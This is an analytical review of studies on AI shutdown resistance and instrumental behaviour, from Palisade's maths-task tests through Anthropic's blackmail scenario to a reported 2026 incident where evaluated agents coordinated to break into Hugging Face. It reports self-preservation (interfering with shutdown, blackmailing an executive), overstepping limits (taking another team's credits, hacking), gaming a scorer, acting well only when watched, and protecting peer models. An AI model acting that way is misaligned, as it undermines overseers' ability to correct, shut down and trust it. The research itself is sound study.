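Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran the best-known shutdown tests at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They gave each model a series of simple maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it bypassed the shutdown and continued with the problems.

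Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, recounts the first trials, from May 2025. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 after the experimenters told it to allow the shutdown. A later version covered thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when the message put shutdown above every other instruction.

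That last drop would be surprising if Grok 4 had a strong survival drive. But 67% is high for a model that had just been told what to do if shutdown and the task conflicted. A strong tendency to finish tasks seems to explain Grok 4's behavior better than ambiguous instructions do.

Chin gives a much higher figure for Grok 4, about 90% even with the strengthened instruction. The two figures may reflect different placements of that instruction. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, notes that Palisade found more resistance when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is hard to explain by ambiguity alone, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority.

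The replication used OpenAI's o4-mini and put the instruction to comply in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%). Palisade had found resistance in 23.4% of 1,000 runs.

Thorstad adds that the test involved a single task and that resisting did no significant harm. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would resist when its own actions were causing a catastrophe.

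### Making the priority explicit

In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind reported a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, with 1,000 runs per condition. They counted the model as complying only if its next action triggered the shutdown. If it first tried to save its answers, they did not count it as complying, although Palisade would not have counted it as resisting.

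| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| User says a shutdown notice may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| User says that complying takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The clarified message told the model to keep requesting tasks as well as to prioritize shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that the model sometimes stopped acting, apparently because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been mistaken attempts to comply.

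The clarified messages also worked for o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. In the BlueDot replication, a version of them reduced o4-mini's rate of resistance from 15% to zero in 100 runs. Zero cases in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate as high as about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

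The runs in which shutdown came after the task are the best evidence against a survival drive. Those models had no instruction to put shutdown first, yet they complied every time. We would expect the same of the coffee robot, which has no reason to stay on after delivering its only coffee.

Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it failed to comply because of the task. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its work or at least avoid losing its progress. It also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of the smaller number with one. In the discussion below the post, a co-author compares this to an escape room, where a player who reaches for a key and hears that taking it will end the game early may assume that getting the key anyway is the puzzle.

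Russell's uncertain robot deferred to its owner because it could learn what she wanted from her decision. Gemini was also unsure what its user wanted, but it had nobody to ask and often doubted that the shutdown notice expressed the user's wishes, so its uncertainty gave it much less reason to defer.

### Whether a clearer instruction removes the drive

A member of Palisade's team replied that the group had never attributed the behaviour to a wish to survive, and that it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. He added that some of the models Palisade tested still resisted shutdown when told that it took precedence over all other instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed part of this when they found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than their own in their test.

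With so many possible prompts, researchers can probably find some that remove almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard each side searched. The Palisade researcher said the team had found the original behaviour on about its second attempt.

One of the DeepMind authors distinguishes "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thinks the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following are enough to explain the results. A commenter replies that the narrow kind is what people have been worried about all along. A model could have a different goal in every conversation and work out each time that avoiding shutdown would help achieve it.

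The commenter is right that Bostrom's thesis doesn't require a lasting wish to survive. But the thesis concerns a wide range of goals, and a test with one set of maths problems can't show that a model would adopt the same means for many different goals.

They also disagree about how much written instructions can achieve. The author thinks the problem is much easier to solve if developers can state constraints in ordinary language and models obey them. The commenter doubts that anyone can list every harmful means in a prompt. An instruction to allow shutdown, for example, might not stop a model from reporting its user to the government. Another participant asked whether a general instruction to follow the user's intent would have stopped the resistance in this test. The author thought not, because the model didn't know what the user intended. The model apparently didn't infer this by common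 sense, although common sense may fill many other gaps in instructions.

### A replacement with the same goals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in a 2025 study called "Agentic Misalignment". In one scenario, the model read in a fictional company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and several other models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Chin reports that the experimenters had deliberately removed less harmful options, and that telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

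In some versions, the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans. In another, the experimenters gave it no explicit goal and told it that its replacement would perform better and have exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the study quoted in a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post.

This is harder to explain as reasoning about means to a goal. The coffee robot had no reason to resist a change if a second robot would take over its round, and a model devoted to the company should likewise welcome a better replacement. But it might doubt the company's description of the replacement. Suppose the model's own service is worth 1, and the replacement's is worth 1.1 if the description is true and 0 if it is false. The model should then prefer to stay if it thinks the description is less than about 91% likely to be true. For blackmail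 to make sense, it would also have to harm the company less than the replacement would.

Some models did express this kind of doubt. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. A few asserted that self-preservation was critical, or cited ethical rules that nobody had given them. Anthropic's researchers suspected a combination of causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' distrust of the set-up. It also seems plausible that the models were imitating thrillers, where affairs, deadlines and compromising emails are common.

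*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds weak but consistent evidence of self-preservation in Anthropic's blackmail study and an earlier study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. In the earlier study, models reasoned explicitly about preserving their preferences. The paper cautions that harmful action was the only way to preserve the model's goal in Anthropic's scenarios, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. But Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real, which would be surprising if it had only been playing along with a test.

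In May 2026, according to Chin, Anthropic reported that training on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI had lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that its more recent models scored at or near zero. This lends some support to the idea that models learned to blackmail from stories, though the training also included explicit principles. Chin concludes that removing blackmail leaves the underlying motive in place, because Anthropic found other bad behaviour in later tests, including helping a user commit fraud and encouraging a user to share private information. Neither obviously involves protecting the model or its goal, so they are weak evidence of a shared motive.

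*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this bias without a blackmail scenario. A model compares a deployed system with a possible replacement twice, using the same performance figures, once in the role of each system. If it recommends keeping the deployed system when it is that system, but replacing it when it is the candidate, its role has affected its recommendation. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than 2% better. A model with a mild preference for staying would behave this way, since staying then gives up little performance, but so would a model that imitates how people argue for their own jobs.

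### When the permitted route is blocked

Most of these tests put a model under an unusual threat, but *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven ordinary office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. Some shortcuts involved shutdown controls or extra resources, and others only bypassed a rule. Each task had eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for a total of 210 runs per version across all models and tasks.

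| Version | Runs with the shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut (baseline) | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 | 8.1% |
| Rules permit it, but it doesn't help | 1 | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid it, and the official route is blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

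Vague rules more than tripled the use of shortcuts. Blocking the official route had a much larger effect, even though the rules were clear. Models took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. Raising the stakes made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that dramatic language was prompting the models to role-play, at least in these tasks.

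The models mostly knew about the rules. The experimenters reviewed all 86 cases and judged that in 83 the model took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of the 83, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had already opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. When the official route left GLM-5.1 short by 500 credits, the model took them from another team's budget and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

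These results fit the predictions of reasoning about means better than any result from the shutdown tests, but a trained habit could also produce them. A model that had often earned reward by trying another tool when one failed would also turn to the shortcut when the official route was blocked, and would ignore a shortcut that did not help. It would not need to work out why the shortcut helped, just as a robot could learn by trial and error to charge before deliveries. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' intentions.

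Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which a model took a shortcut, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one. In a follow-up with the Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, they took one in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The reporting option gives a model something acceptable to do when it can't complete a task, and the maths test had no such option.

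### Whether reinforcement learning strengthens the tendency

If models learn to resist shutdown because training rewards finishing tasks, more of that training should make them resist more. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on topics such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model judges whether each answer shows instrumental reasoning.

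In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used these tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They chose it because its developers had released copies from many stages. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally underwent reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

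The share of answers that showed instrumental reasoning was 25.0% after the imitation stage and 38.2% after the training on pairs. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. Between the imitation stage and the end of training, the model stopped giving such answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on 3 others. In preliminary results for a larger version with 32 billion parameters, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the same period.

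This rise and fall doesn't fit a simple link between reinforcement learning and instrumental behaviour. Comparing only the first and last stages would have missed the rise, and stopping at the peak would have led to the opposite conclusion. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on checkable problems may narrow a model's behaviour to the kinds of reasoning that solve them, without creating an open-ended pressure to seek power.

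However, the measurements are fairly rough. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and only 55% at the peak. The experimenters also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have run out of room before writing anything indicating an instrumental drive. The benchmark scores what a model writes about a scenario, but a habit of pushing past obstacles might show up only when the model has a task and the tools to finish it.

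### Models that protect other models

In a 2026 study from the University of California, Yujin Potter and colleagues gave models a job that could lead to the shutdown of another AI system. A model might have to grade the other system's work, knowing that a low grade would shut that system down. Company files or a memory summary described how well the two had worked together. Some models inflated the grade, interfered with the shutdown, or disobeyed instructions by moving the other system's files to safety. They did so more often for systems they had a good working history with.

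Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting anyone (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The records of past cooperation were still a strong cue, since the task itself gave the model no reason to consider them.

Protecting a colleague doesn't help a model grade it honestly, so the behaviour is not a means to the assigned task. In comments published by Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may be copying patterns in human data or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, provides some evidence for this. Across four models, the experimenters found no significant difference between protecting an AI system from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired. If the models had been acting out of solidarity with other machines, they would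 have protected the AI system more.

The replication covered five of the original models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and working history. It mostly reproduced the effect of a good working history, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Ambiguous instructions don't explain the behaviour well. According to another model that classified the transcripts, in 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead.

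The replication also followed a different version of OLMo-3-7B through its training. The combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3% after the imitation stage, 17.5% after the training on pairs and 15.1% in the finished model. But the rate at which the model moved files against instructions fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate at which it behaved well only when it believed someone was watching rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A benchmark that tested only whether the model moved files against instructions would have shown a large improvement.

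### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task in the evaluation, ExploitGym, was to break into a piece of software using a particular flaw. Nobody had designed the evaluation as a test of instrumental drives. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

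Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They conclude that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because the flaw could not be used in the way the task required. They had worked out how to produce the answer the scorer required, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do. The agents hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

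If this account is right, the attack was several steps removed from the agents' instructions. The agents were trying to get a passing score and thought they had to deceive the scorer to get it. To do that, they needed to know how the scorer worked, which led them to Hugging Face. By Ward and colleagues' test, getting into Hugging Face was an intended means if the agents would have left the company alone had they been certain to learn about the scorer some other way. Nobody has run that comparison, and Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model involved.

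Ambiguity about what the agents were allowed to do doesn't explain the attack well, because they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Their situation was more like that of the office models whose official route was blocked. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, but this rate isn't comparable with the office models' because the board had mostly attracted agents looking for a way to cheat.

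The agents don't seem to have put their own survival first. Some risked ruining their own runs in experiments to get information for the others. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left, or told them they had no score left to lose. If such an agent cared only about its own score, it would have had little reason to refuse, but also no reason to help. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help peers, which resembles the behaviour in the University of California study.

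The transcripts are better evidence of what the agents were trying to do than of why they were disposed to do it. The investigators had no comparison group with clearer instructions or with only solvable tasks, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so some of what looks like new reasoning in July may have been a habit that training had already rewarded.
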